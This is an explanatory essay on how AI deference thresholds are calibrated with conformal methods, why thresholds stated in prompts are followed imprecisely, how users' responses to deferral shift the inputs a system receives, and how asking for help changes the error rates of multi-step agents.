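# How deference thresholds change the inputs an AI system receives, and what this does to calibration

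## What is a deference threshold, and what does its calibration assume?

A deference threshold is the confidence level above which an automated system acts on its own answer. For each task, the system estimates how likely its answer is to be right. If that estimate is above the threshold, the system acts. Otherwise it defers, which can mean abstaining, asking for help or handing the task to a person. Image classifiers, chatbots and robots can all work this way. In each case, a system that is right 90 percent of the time is far more useful if it defers on most of the other 10 percent.

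Operators usually choose the threshold, written λ, by looking at past tasks whose right answers they know. This works as long as future tasks resemble past ones, but the threshold itself affects which tasks come next. People notice which requests come back unanswered and may change what they send, and an agent that stops to ask for help ends up in different situations from one that continues. The old data then no longer represent the tasks the system receives. Recalibrating on newer data may correct this mismatch or, by changing the threshold, create another.

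Suppose an assistant answers billing questions for a telephone company. A customer asks why the March bill went up, and the assistant drafts a reply with a confidence of 0.91. The customer gets the draft if the threshold λ is 0.84, but the question goes to staff if λ is 0.95, so a larger λ means more deferral.

The threshold λ has to be set from data. Setting it to 0.95 does not ensure an error rate of 5 percent or less, because a confidence score need not be a probability. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, had ten language models state their confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 0.91, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.84.

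### Choosing λ from past cases

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn any confidence score, however poor, into a rule with a guaranteed error rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. "Split" refers to holding some labelled cases back from training; these are the calibration data. In the textbook form the output is a set of plausible answers that contains the right one with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the operator will accept. For deferral, slightly different bookkeeping is handier:

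1. Run the system on n past tasks that played no part in its training, and record each draft answer and its confidence.
2. Give each case a score. If the draft was wrong, the score is the system's confidence in it. If the draft was right, the score is 0. A system with threshold λ would have acted wrongly on exactly those cases whose score is above λ.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and set λ equal to the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
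4. If that rank is larger than n, defer everything.

Suppose the telephone company has 99 old billing questions and accepts wrong replies on 5 percent of questions. The assistant's drafts are wrong on twelve of them. Those cases are scored by the assistant's confidence, which gives 0.97, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79 and six lower values, and the other 87 cases score 0. The rank is ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95, and the 95th smallest of 99 scores is the fifth largest, so λ = 0.84. At that threshold, four of the 99 customers, or 4.04 percent, would have received a wrong reply. This is a little stricter than the target because there are only 99 cases. With fewer than 19 cases, the rank would exceed n, and the assistant could not answer anything under this guarantee.

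The guarantee follows from counting. If nothing distinguishes the new question from the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks when all the scores are sorted together. It exceeds the 95th smallest old score only if it takes one of the top five ranks, which has probability 5/100. This holds however good the assistant is, and whether or not its confidence is meaningful. A meaningless score still gives a valid threshold, but one that sends staff a great many questions the assistant would have got right.

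The 5 percent is an average over both the possible calibration sets and the tasks that might arrive next. An operator has only one calibration set, and the long-run error rate of the resulting threshold varies from one set to another. With 99 cases, the standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points, so an operator who made no mistakes could by chance have an error rate of 8 percent. With 999 cases, it is about 0.7 points. The guarantee also averages over customers, and Angelopoulos and Bates point out that it can hold even if every error falls on a single group. If the operator can identify the groups in advance, it can address this by setting a separate threshold for each.

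Conformal risk control extends the recipe from right-or-wrong mistakes to any bounded loss that never increases as λ increases. It picks the smallest λ whose average loss on the calibration data is at most α − (B − α)/n, where B is the largest possible loss. If a mistake counts as 1 and anything else as 0, then B = 1, and the bound in the billing example is 0.05 − 0.95/99 = 4/99, which allows the same four errors as before. The general form is useful when some mistakes are worse than others, such as when the loss is the amount of money wrongly credited to a customer, up to some cap.

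### Two error rates

The α in these calculations is a share of all tasks received. A deferred question adds no error, but it stays in the denominator. A customer who has just received a reply cares about something else, namely how many of the replies that the assistant sends are wrong. If coverage is the share of tasks on which the system acts, then

error rate among tasks acted on = error rate over all tasks ÷ coverage.

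The error rate over all questions can be very different from the error rate among answered questions. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of prompting language models to decline factual questions about obscure subjects. Without any such prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 97 percent of the questions and got 53 percent of those wrong, so 52 percent of all questions got a wrong answer. When explicitly invited to reply "I don't know", it answered 29 percent and got 22 percent of those wrong, or 6 percent of all questions. The error rate over all questions fell by a factor of eight, while the rate among answered questions fell by a factor of 2.4.

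If the tasks stay the same, raising λ can never increase the error rate over all tasks, but it can increase the rate among tasks acted on. Say the assistant replies to ten questions and gets two wrong. The operator raises λ, and the four questions that now go to staff all happen to have correct drafts. There are now two errors in six replies, so the rate has risen from 20 to 33 percent. Ordinary risk control therefore does not apply to the rate among tasks acted on, and Angelopoulos and Bates use a more cautious procedure. For each candidate λ, they compute the upper end of a confidence interval for this rate. They start at the strictest threshold and relax it for as long as that upper end stays at or below α. The guarantee holds with a probability that the operator chooses in advance.

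The two rates also diverge when λ stays fixed and the mix of tasks changes. Suppose the assistant replies to 90 percent of routine questions, and 5 percent of those replies are wrong. It replies to only 10 percent of questions about disputed charges, and 30 percent of those replies are wrong.

| Per 1,000 questions | Replies sent | Wrong replies | Errors as share of all questions | Errors as share of replies |
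|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 routine, 200 disputes | 740 | 42 | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| 400 routine, 600 disputes | 420 | 36 | 3.6% | 8.6% |
| 1,000 routine, no disputes | 900 | 45 | 4.5% | 5.0% |

When disputes become common, the operator's figure improves from 4.2 to 3.6 percent, but a customer who gets a reply is 50 percent more likely to get a wrong one. When disputes vanish, the operator's figure worsens and the customer's risk falls. The assistant and its threshold are the same in all three rows.

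### Stated thresholds and enforced ones

In the setups described so far, software outside the model compares a number with λ. A shortcut with language models is to write the threshold into the prompt and let the model decide. Several studies from 2026 tested this and found that it does not work very well.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proposed stating the scoring rule in each test question. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t. Scoring abstentions 0 and subtracting a penalty L for each error sets the same threshold, with t = L/(1+L), so a penalty of 3 gives t = 0.75. They tried this method on 4,326 short factual questions with four frontier models from late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro,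 GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). All four abstained more as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 they all scored worse than a program that always abstains.

Wang and colleagues found even less movement when they varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100. The models' abstention rates barely changed, although at a penalty of 100 it makes sense to answer only when more than 99 percent sure. Telling the models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

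The way the prompt offers abstention does affect how often models abstain. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested twelve versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). Adding one line to the prompt that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20 to 91 percent at t = 0.75. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. This seems to conflict with Zong and colleagues' finding that the announced reward for abstaining had the strongest effect of anything in their prompts, since t is such a reward. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns anything at all matters more than how much it earns.

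In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that abstention is still related to confidence. They first measured each model's confidence on multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, and then offered that option. GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted its abstentions far better than the difficulty of the question did. They also added a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction to Gemma 3 27B's internal activations. Its abstention rate fell from 66.5 percent at the low-confidence end to 7 percent at the high-confidence end.

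They then instructed the models to abstain when their confidence was below a threshold, which was varied in steps from 0 to 100 percent. Models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not switch from answering to abstaining at the instructed confidence. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was roughly 1.8 × confidence − 98, in percentage points. At 80 percent confidence, GPT-4o therefore abstained half the time when the instructed threshold was only 46 percent, whereas a model following the instruction would always have answered. A model that weighed confidence and threshold equally would have a multiplier of 1, but the multipliers for the four models ranged from 0.66 to 1.80. The results also depended on the prompt's wording. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent,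 and the experimenters had to search among twenty paraphrases for a prompt that worked.

These results are broadly consistent. Confidence influences abstention, but a number in the prompt shifts the cut-off only imprecisely, by an amount that depends on the model and the phrasing. Larger models may respond better, since the cut-off at least moved in the right direction in the frontier models but not in the small ones, so newer models may also improve. But an operator who needs to know where the cut-off lies should enforce it outside the model.

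Enforcing a threshold does not correct inflated confidence. When Wang and colleagues applied the optimal cut-off to the models' stated confidence, instead of letting the models decide whether to answer, all ten improved their scores on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5-mini went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale where always abstaining scores 0. Every model still scored below 0 because its stated confidence was too high. Moon first corrected the confidence scores, using questions with known answers, and then enforced the threshold. The share of questions answered then fell as the threshold rose, as it should, from 46 percent at t = 0.5 to 17 percent at 0.75 and 4 percent at 0.9. At 0.5, this method clearly beat leaving the decision to the models.

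In that successful test, the correction data came from the same pool as the test questions. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, whose questions tend to be about obscure facts, the enforced threshold of 0.75 let through 29 percent of questions and did worse than always abstaining. When Moon fitted it on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, it erred towards caution.

### Exchangeability and the loop

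The counting argument for conformal thresholds has one assumption, which a change of question set like this breaks. The n old cases and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this. Exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. If the assistant is more often confidently wrong on the new kind of question, the new score lands in the top five ranks more than 5 percent of the time, and the 5 percent guarantee no longer holds.

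Inputs often come to differ from the calibration data for reasons unrelated to the threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a diagnostic model whose calibration scans came half from infants and half from adults, used in a hospital where infants are 5 percent of patients. An operator who knows the true proportions can reweight the calibration scans to match.

A deference threshold can also cause the mismatch by itself. The operator calibrates the threshold on last quarter's questions. What customers send next depends partly on what the assistant answered and what it passed to staff under that threshold. The operator then calibrates the following quarter's threshold on these new questions, and customers respond to that one too.

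To reason about this loop one needs a name for the link between threshold and inputs. Let D(λ) be the distribution of cases, each a task together with its right answer, that arrives once threshold λ is in use. If people and surroundings ignore the threshold, D(λ) is the same for every λ and the conformal guarantee stands. Otherwise, write R(λ, D) for the error rate over all tasks when a system with threshold λ meets cases from a distribution D. Calibrating on data from the time of the old threshold ensures that, on average,

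R(λ_new, D(λ_old)) ≤ α.

The error rate that the operator will actually experience is R(λ_new, D(λ_new)), and the calibration data contain no draws from D(λ_new).

The error rate over all tasks can rise even when the questions become easier. Suppose 80 percent of the old questions were routine and the rest were disputes. The new threshold gives an error rate of 4.2 percent across all these questions, including deferred ones, which is below the target of 4.3 percent. Customers with disputes then tire of being passed along and call the staff directly, so only the easier, routine questions remain. The error rate rises to 4.5 percent because most of the disputes had been deferred, and those deferrals had kept the average down.

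Collecting more of the old data does not help, since it only makes the estimate of R(λ, D(λ_old)) more precise. But if no event differs in probability by more than ε between D(λ_old) and D(λ_new), the error rate cannot exceed α + ε. This bound is safe but usually very loose. In the example just given, ε is at least 0.2, the share of disputes that disappeared, so the bound allows an error rate above 24 percent, while the actual rate is 4.5 percent. A tighter bound requires knowing how the inputs respond to λ.

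## How do people change what they send to a system that defers?

People can respond to a higher deference threshold in at least four ways. They can stop sending the hard requests that tend to come back unanswered, which makes the incoming tasks easier. They can take their easy requests elsewhere because the system's questions are more trouble than its help is worth, or they can notice that the answers they do get are reliable and start sending harder requests. Both make the incoming tasks harder. People can also reword a request until the system accepts it, which can make the tasks easier or harder.

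Suppose the telephone company has just raised λ, and the assistant now has the same rates as before. It replies to 90 percent of routine questions, and 5 percent of those replies are wrong. It replies to 10 percent of disputes, and 30 percent of those replies are wrong. The table keeps these rates fixed and changes only what customers send.

| Customers' response | Questions received | Replies sent | Wrong replies | Errors as share of all questions | Errors as share of replies |
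|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (800 routine, 200 disputes) | 1,000 | 740 | 42 | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Half the disputes stop coming | 900 | 730 | 39 | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| Half the routine questions stop coming | 600 | 380 | 24 | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Customers reword deferred disputes up to four times | 1,619 | 802 | 61 | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| Trust brings 200 more disputes | 1,200 | 760 | 48 | 4.0% | 6.3% |

Error rates are the same whether the system loses half its routine questions or gains 200 disputes, because either change leaves two routine questions for every dispute. An operator who watches only percentages therefore cannot tell whether customers are leaving or gaining trust. The operator can tell from the number of questions received, which falls in the first case and rises in the second.

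When people send fewer disputes, the error rate over all questions again rises, because 100 disputes lead to only 3 wrong replies while 100 routine questions lead to 4.5. This effect depends on the threshold λ. At a lower threshold, the assistant might reply to 30 percent of disputes. If 30 percent of those replies were still wrong, 100 disputes would lead to 9 wrong replies, and receiving fewer disputes would lower the error rate.

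Surveys of these responses record what people say they would do, and usage logs record what people did under whatever settings they had. Measuring D(λ) requires an experiment that changes the threshold and records what people send afterwards, but a search found no such experiment. The closest experiments change how often a system stays silent or asks, but give participants a fixed set of tasks. Simulations, such as the one with artificial loan applicants in a later section, assume a response instead of measuring it.

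### Dropping requests that would come back anyway

A customer who can guess which questions the assistant will defer has a reason not to ask them. Suppose typing a question takes two minutes and a reply from the assistant saves fifteen minutes in the queue for staff. A routine question has a 90 percent chance of a reply, so asking it saves 13.5 minutes on average. A dispute has a 10 percent chance, so asking saves an average of 1.5 minutes, which is less than the typing takes, and the customer does better to call staff at once. The break-even chance of a reply is 2/15, or about 13 percent. As λ rises, the hardest kinds of question fall below that level first. If the assistant instead passes each deferred question straight to staff and the customer loses no time, nobody has a reason to stop asking.

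Coding agents meet one condition for this response, since they defer more on hard tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers a usage study that Anthropic published in February 2026. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest. Its default settings at the time also required approval for every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* argued that these approvals kept developers from starting a large task and walking away. If so, developers would send smaller tasks to an agent that asks more. But Anthropic was making the case for a product that asks less, and it did not measure task size.

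Some usage figures are consistent with the argument but do not establish it. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, people oversaw 87 percent of agents' actions on simple tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. This may be because developers reserve large jobs for setups that rarely interrupt them, or because skilled developers both attempt harder work and supervise less. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who adopted auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user, submitted about 25 percent more packages of code changes. But these customers chose the mode themselves, and the count does not measure whether their tasks became harder.

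### Leaving because the questions are a nuisance

Answering a request for confirmation takes the user about the same effort whether the task is small or large. If each one takes a minute, four of them make an agent useless for a job that takes three minutes by hand, but they hardly matter for a three-hour job. Users therefore stop sending small, easy tasks first. Which tasks they stop sending depends partly on how the system defers, since returning requests unanswered discourages hard ones instead. Long jobs can be an exception, as in Anthropic's point about walking away, because forty questions keep the developer at the desk.

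Johari and Schmit (2018), in *Learning with Abandonment*, modelled users who tolerate a service up to some limit and then leave for good. Their examples include newsletters that arrive too often. Each user has a hidden tolerance θ, and F(x) is the share of users whose tolerance is below x. In each period the platform chooses an intensity x. It earns r(x) if x is within the user's tolerance, and otherwise the user leaves. One might expect the platform to start low and increase x gradually to find each user's limit. Johari and Schmit proved that, if tolerances stay fixed, the best policy is to use the same x throughout, namely the one that maximises

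r(x) × (1 − F(x)).

A platform could use y now and a higher value z next period, or it could use z in both periods. Users with a tolerance below y leave under either plan. By next period, the platform will have learned nothing about the other users that would change its choice, so if z is the best choice then, it is also the best choice now.

Suppose the billing assistant passes a share x of questions to staff. If customers' tolerances for this are spread evenly between 0 and 50 percent, a share 1 − 2x of them stays. Suppose also that each remaining customer is worth 0.2 + x, because more deferral prevents costly mistakes. The average value per original customer, (0.2 + x)(1 − 2x), is largest at x = 0.15, where 70 percent of customers stay.

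Permanent departures also complicate calibration. If the assistant defers 30 percent of questions for a month and then goes back to 15 percent, the customers who would accept 15 percent but not 30 do not return. The questions it receives then depend on the highest level of deferral the operator has ever used, whereas D(λ) depends only on the current threshold. Johari and Schmit also studied a milder version, in which a user leaves only with some probability after a bad experience. In that case, the best policy is to experiment for a while and then settle on a constant level. Neither version links customers' tolerance to the difficulty of their questions, and the remaining questions become harder only if the customers who leave are mainly those with easy ones.

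Most users seem to find needless questions only mildly annoying. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) extracted 6,623 complaints about agents' conduct from Reddit posts. Only 81 were about agents that asked when they should have gone ahead, while 276 were about agents that took consequential steps without asking. In a follow-up survey of 73 experienced users, needless asking averaged 1.93 out of 5 for severity, among the mildest of 23 kinds of failure. The survey probably missed people who had already given up on agents out of annoyance.

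For some actions, people want the system to ask first. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with an agent. The students most wanted the agent to ask before sending an email to a professor (4.65 out of 5). They also trusted it least with that task, although checking a final assignment before submission had higher stakes. A threshold that triggers questions mostly before irreversible, visible actions may therefore drive away fewer people than one that triggers the same number of questions at random.

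People may also keep using the system but stop reading its questions. Alarm designers call this the cry-wolf effect, where operators pay less attention to an alarm after many false ones. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) summarises older evidence from hospitals. Large numbers of alerts from clinical software caused fatigue and substantially reduced how many alerts clinicians accepted. In a study of diagnostic radiologists, two of three departments found the AI tools so demanding that they stopped using the output.

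In a much larger experiment on attention by Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one approval request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers blocked it. About 17 percent did so early in a session, compared with about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. The experiment observed actual behaviour, but the vendor did not randomise the number of earlier requests. Testers who clicked through quickly may have reached 50 requests more often, and people tire over time however many requests they see. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects.

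In ordinary use, developers approved 97 percent of such requests but rejected 39 percent of Claude Code's plans, so they do read some of what they are asked to approve. Time pressure may partly explain the high approval rate. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee described approving requests without much thought in the rush to deliver something, while 70.1 percent of survey respondents were more attentive when the work was important or risky. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who watch the agent's output and interrupt when necessary examine approval requests less closely. Careless approval doesn't necessarily change which tasks people send, but it corrupts any labels based on those approvals, which matters for overconfidence.

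### Rewording requests and switching the questions off

In the table's rewording row, each attempt at a dispute has a 10 percent chance of getting a reply. A customer who tries up to five times has a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 percent chance, so the assistant now answers about four times as many disputes at the same threshold.

The error rate looks like a problem only if the operator counts questions rather than messages. The 61 wrong replies are 3.7 percent of the 1,619 messages, which is better than the original 4.2 percent. But those messages came from only 1,000 questions, and 6.1 percent of the questions ended in a wrong reply. Repeated attempts at a question also share one right answer, so a calibration set that treats them as separate cases contains less independent information than its size suggests.

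These figures assume that rewording affects only the chance of acceptance. When a customer adds a missing date or account number, the question becomes easier, and accuracy may rise along with confidence. But a phrasing that only raises the confidence score makes wrong replies more common. Moon's one-line change to the prompt showed that wording alone can have large effects.

There is little direct evidence. When Mittal and colleagues asked for longer-term remedies after an agent's failure, 36 percent of the proposals were changes to the agent's instructions. These are stated intentions, and they concern failures of all kinds, not just deferrals. *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed real sessions with coding agents and found that users interrupted or corrected the agent on 50.2 percent of prompts. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, so most of these follow-ups probably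 corrected its work rather than retried a deferred request. Still, when corrections and interruptions are this frequent, the number of prompts in a log is a poor guide to the number of separate tasks.

Users can also bypass the threshold. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. The share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off. Nobody varied the number of requests to test whether it caused users to bypass them. Whatever the cause, this matters for calibration because the sessions in which the threshold still operates come from a selected group of users, whose tasks may differ from everyone else's.

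### Sending harder requests as trust grows

Deferral can bring in harder tasks through trust only if it increases trust and people who trust the system more send it harder tasks. Different studies address the two steps.

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the first. Ten participants spent two days organising a simulated seminar series with an agent that flagged unusual cases and asked what to do. Their average comfort with letting it draft and send emails rose from about 3 to 4.3 out of 7, and their reported reliance from 4.90 to 5.75. Several participants valued the flags, and one felt able to skim the rest of the screen because the agent would stop when it could not work out what to do. Comfort did not rise significantly for emails that clarify a misunderstanding, which rarely follow a template. But all ten used the same version, and the agent was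 also learning their preferences, so we cannot tell how much of the change came from the flags.

There is more data on the second step, mostly about what people want. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of agents. Respondents who trusted the agent more, or had already used AI for the task, wanted more automation. People who like automation may simply be more inclined to trust and use AI.

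Failures do not necessarily end this trust. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, participants each rated five kinds of failure, for 365 ratings in total. On a five-point scale, people who had experienced a failure rated their willingness to delegate again 0.87 points higher than people who considered it plausible but had not experienced it. Experiencing a failure may teach people that they can manage it. Alternatively, people put off by a failure may have stopped using agents. If so, a survey of frequent users would miss them and find the same gap even if nobody had changed their mind.

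In usage data, experienced users supervise the system less. In the Anthropic study that The Decoder covers, new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with around 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from about 5 to 9 percent of work steps, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. According to the copy of Anthropic's text in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), part of this shift may reflect users moving from the default of manual approval to giving the agent more independence as they learned what it could do. Users for whom the agent worked badly were also less likely to reach 750 sessions.

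How long an agent works without stopping is a closer proxy for task difficulty than how little users supervise it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of this duration rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. Anthropic points out that the rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were also setting more ambitious tasks. But the product was improving too, and nobody had changed a deference threshold during this period.

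### Experiments that change how often a system defers

Wolczynski and colleagues came closest to randomising a threshold. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions with advice from an AI. For roughly half of them, chosen at random, the AI gave no advice on two of the decisions, and the instructions explained that it would advise only when its input was likely to help. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option on them.

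The result depended on participants' self-rated expertise. Among the 115 who rated themselves highest, abstention raised acceptance of later advice from 38.2 to 53.3 percent. Among the other 340, acceptance fell from 73.4 to 68.1 percent, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The difference in abstention's effect between the two groups was statistically significant. If abstention affects what people ask in the same way it affects whether they accept advice, a higher threshold would attract more questions from confident users and perhaps fewer from everyone else. Confident users may well ask harder questions, but the experiment did not test this.

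Two features of the experiment limit what we can learn from it about thresholds. The abstaining AI was silent on randomly chosen decisions, whereas a real threshold produces silence mainly on hard ones. And on those decisions, the control group's AI advised people to pick the other of two good options, even if they had already chosen well. Some of the self-rated experts' greater openness to advice may come from not receiving these unhelpful suggestions.

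A second experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), compared three ways of controlling an agent, which were human approval, an automatic mode, and rules that users wrote in advance. When the agent's requests to go beyond its task reached participants, they approved 40.3 percent under human approval, 46.1 percent under the automatic mode and 66.8 percent under their own rules. People who have written their own rules may assume that whatever still reaches them is safe. The results suggest that the system for deciding when to ask affects how people answer, but participants again had no choice over the tasks. The analysis was also exploratory, and the experimenters added participants to the rules group after the original randomisation.

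### How to measure the response

A trial to measure D(λ) would assign thresholds to users at random and let them choose what to send. The telephone company could give half its customers λ = 0.84 and the other half λ = 0.95. Each customer should keep the same threshold for every question, because customers whose threshold keeps changing cannot learn what to expect.

For every question that arrives, the company would record the assistant's draft and its confidence, even when the question goes to staff. Staff would then establish the right answer for a random sample from each group. With these records, the company can calculate how any threshold would have performed on either group's questions. The difference

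R(0.95, D(0.95)) − R(0.95, D(0.84))

isolates the effect of the changed inputs, since both terms use the same threshold. The company should also count calls that go straight to staff and keep customers who stop asking in the analysis. Excluding inactive customers would hide the departures that the trial is supposed to detect.

The trial has to last long enough for habits to change. The finance experiment took about fifteen minutes and the seminar study two days, but in Anthropic's data, supervision was still changing after hundreds of sessions. A customer who has three sessions a day would take 250 days to reach 750. The company could continue until the weekly difference between the groups levels off, then move a randomly chosen part of the 0.95 group back to 0.84. If their questions never become similar to those of customers who had 0.84 throughout, the inputs depend on past thresholds as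 well as the present one.

The trial's ability to detect a shift in what people ask depends more on the number of users than on the number of questions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that the autonomy developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities, and questions from the same person are likely to be similar too. Suppose 2,000 customers ask 20 questions each, and a fifth of all questions are disputes. If the 40,000 questions were independent, the trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 1.1 percentage points in that share. If questions from the same customer have a correlation of 0.3, they carry only as much information as about 6,000 independent questions (40,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3)), and the shift would have to be about 3 points for the trial to have the same chance of detecting it.

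Users may also influence one another. Colleagues share phrasings that get a request accepted, and a team may agree on common permission settings. If people with the lower threshold copy habits from people with the higher one, the two groups become more alike and the trial underestimates how much users respond to the threshold. Randomising whole teams avoids most of this problem. To measure the influence, an operator can give the higher threshold to nobody in some teams, half the members in others and everyone in the rest. Any difference between low-threshold users in mixed teams and those in teams where nobody has the higher threshold must then come from their colleagues.

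Customers can affect each other through the staff even if they never speak. If the group with λ = 0.95 sends many more questions to the same employees, everyone waits longer, and customers in the other group may also change what they ask. Separate staff queues would prevent this, as long as each queue has the staffing it would have if its threshold applied to all customers.

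## How does asking for help change the situations an agent reaches?

When a task takes many steps, the threshold changes the inputs the agent receives even if people keep sending the same tasks, because each action or request for help leads to the next situation. An agent that frequently asks for help stays in situations its helper would have chosen, while one that seldom asks has to work with the results of its own mistakes.

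Suppose the telephone company lets its assistant move a customer's contract to a new address, which takes ten steps. While the task is on course, 2 percent of the assistant's steps are wrong. An uncorrected error, such as opening the wrong contract, takes the task off course. From then on, 20 percent of the assistant's steps are wrong, and it does not recover without help. If staff check every step and correct every error, the assistant never works off course, so the recorded error rate stays at 2 percent.

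Without help, the chance that the assistant is already off course at step ten is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 16.6 percent. Its expected error rate at that step is

0.834 × 2% + 0.166 × 20% ≈ 5.0%.

The table shows the share of proposed steps that are wrong. In the middle column, the threshold sends half of the wrong proposals to staff, who correct them and put the task back on course.

| Step | Staff correct every error | Staff correct half | No help |
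|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 3.6% | 13.3% |

If the company accepts errors on 2.5 percent of steps, the records from fully checked runs suggest that the assistant needs no help, but working alone it would get an average of 3.5 percent of the ten steps wrong. More such records would not reveal the higher error rate, because they contain no off-course steps. Records from unaided runs, by contrast, overstate the error rate of an assistant that will have help.

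Help can also let an agent reach harder situations. An assistant that always gets stuck at step four never reaches step nine without help, so its performance there can be measured only in runs where it gets help. *LHAW* (2026), which studies agents on long tasks with unclear instructions, lists delay as one drawback of asking a question. The surroundings can also change while the agent waits, as when other drivers respond to a self-driving car that has stopped.

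### Why errors compound

Imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert's actions. The agent can predict those actions well on held-out data and still do badly when it acts, because each mistake changes what it sees next and the expert never showed it how to recover. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) credits Pomerleau with first observing this problem in 1989.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations the expert reaches, T the number of steps, and J the expected total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

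J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The learner has T chances to make a first mistake, each with a probability of about ε, and that mistake can lead to errors on up to T steps. For the ten-step contract move, the bound allows 10² × 0.02 = 2 errors per task, ten times as many as the checked runs suggest. The assistant actually makes 0.35, since it still gets most steps right when off course. If it got every step after its first mistake wrong, it would make 1.04 errors in ten steps and 3.71 in twenty, so doubling the length would multiply the errors by about 3.6.

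*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the bound improves if ε is measured in the situations that the learner itself reaches. If one wrong action adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the total extra cost is at most uTε. When the expert can soon repair any mistake, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. After an irreversible mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than before. In the contract example, ε on unaided runs is 3.5 percent and u is 1, so the bound gives 0.35 errors, which is exactly right.

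Their algorithm, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), collects data from the learner's own situations:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action.
3. The learner retrains on all the data so far, and step 2 begins again.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one version of the learner does nearly as well in the situations it reaches as the best single policy does on all the collected data. This is reassuring only if some policy available to the learner handles all the collected situations well.

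In a kart-racing game, a learner trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off the track, no matter how many laps it trained on. With DAgger, the learner stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the learner trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further away and so never showed how to get free. DAgger's learner reached those spots, and the expert labelled them with the action to take, so it learned to escape. It did slightly better when the expert took over some of the time in early rounds, possibly because this freed Mario and led to more varied situations.

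Ross and colleagues also bounded how much such takeovers change the data. If each run has T steps and the expert takes over at random on a share β of steps, at most a share Tβ of runs contain any takeover. The other runs are the same as they would have been without an expert, so the takeovers change the probability of any event by at most Tβ.

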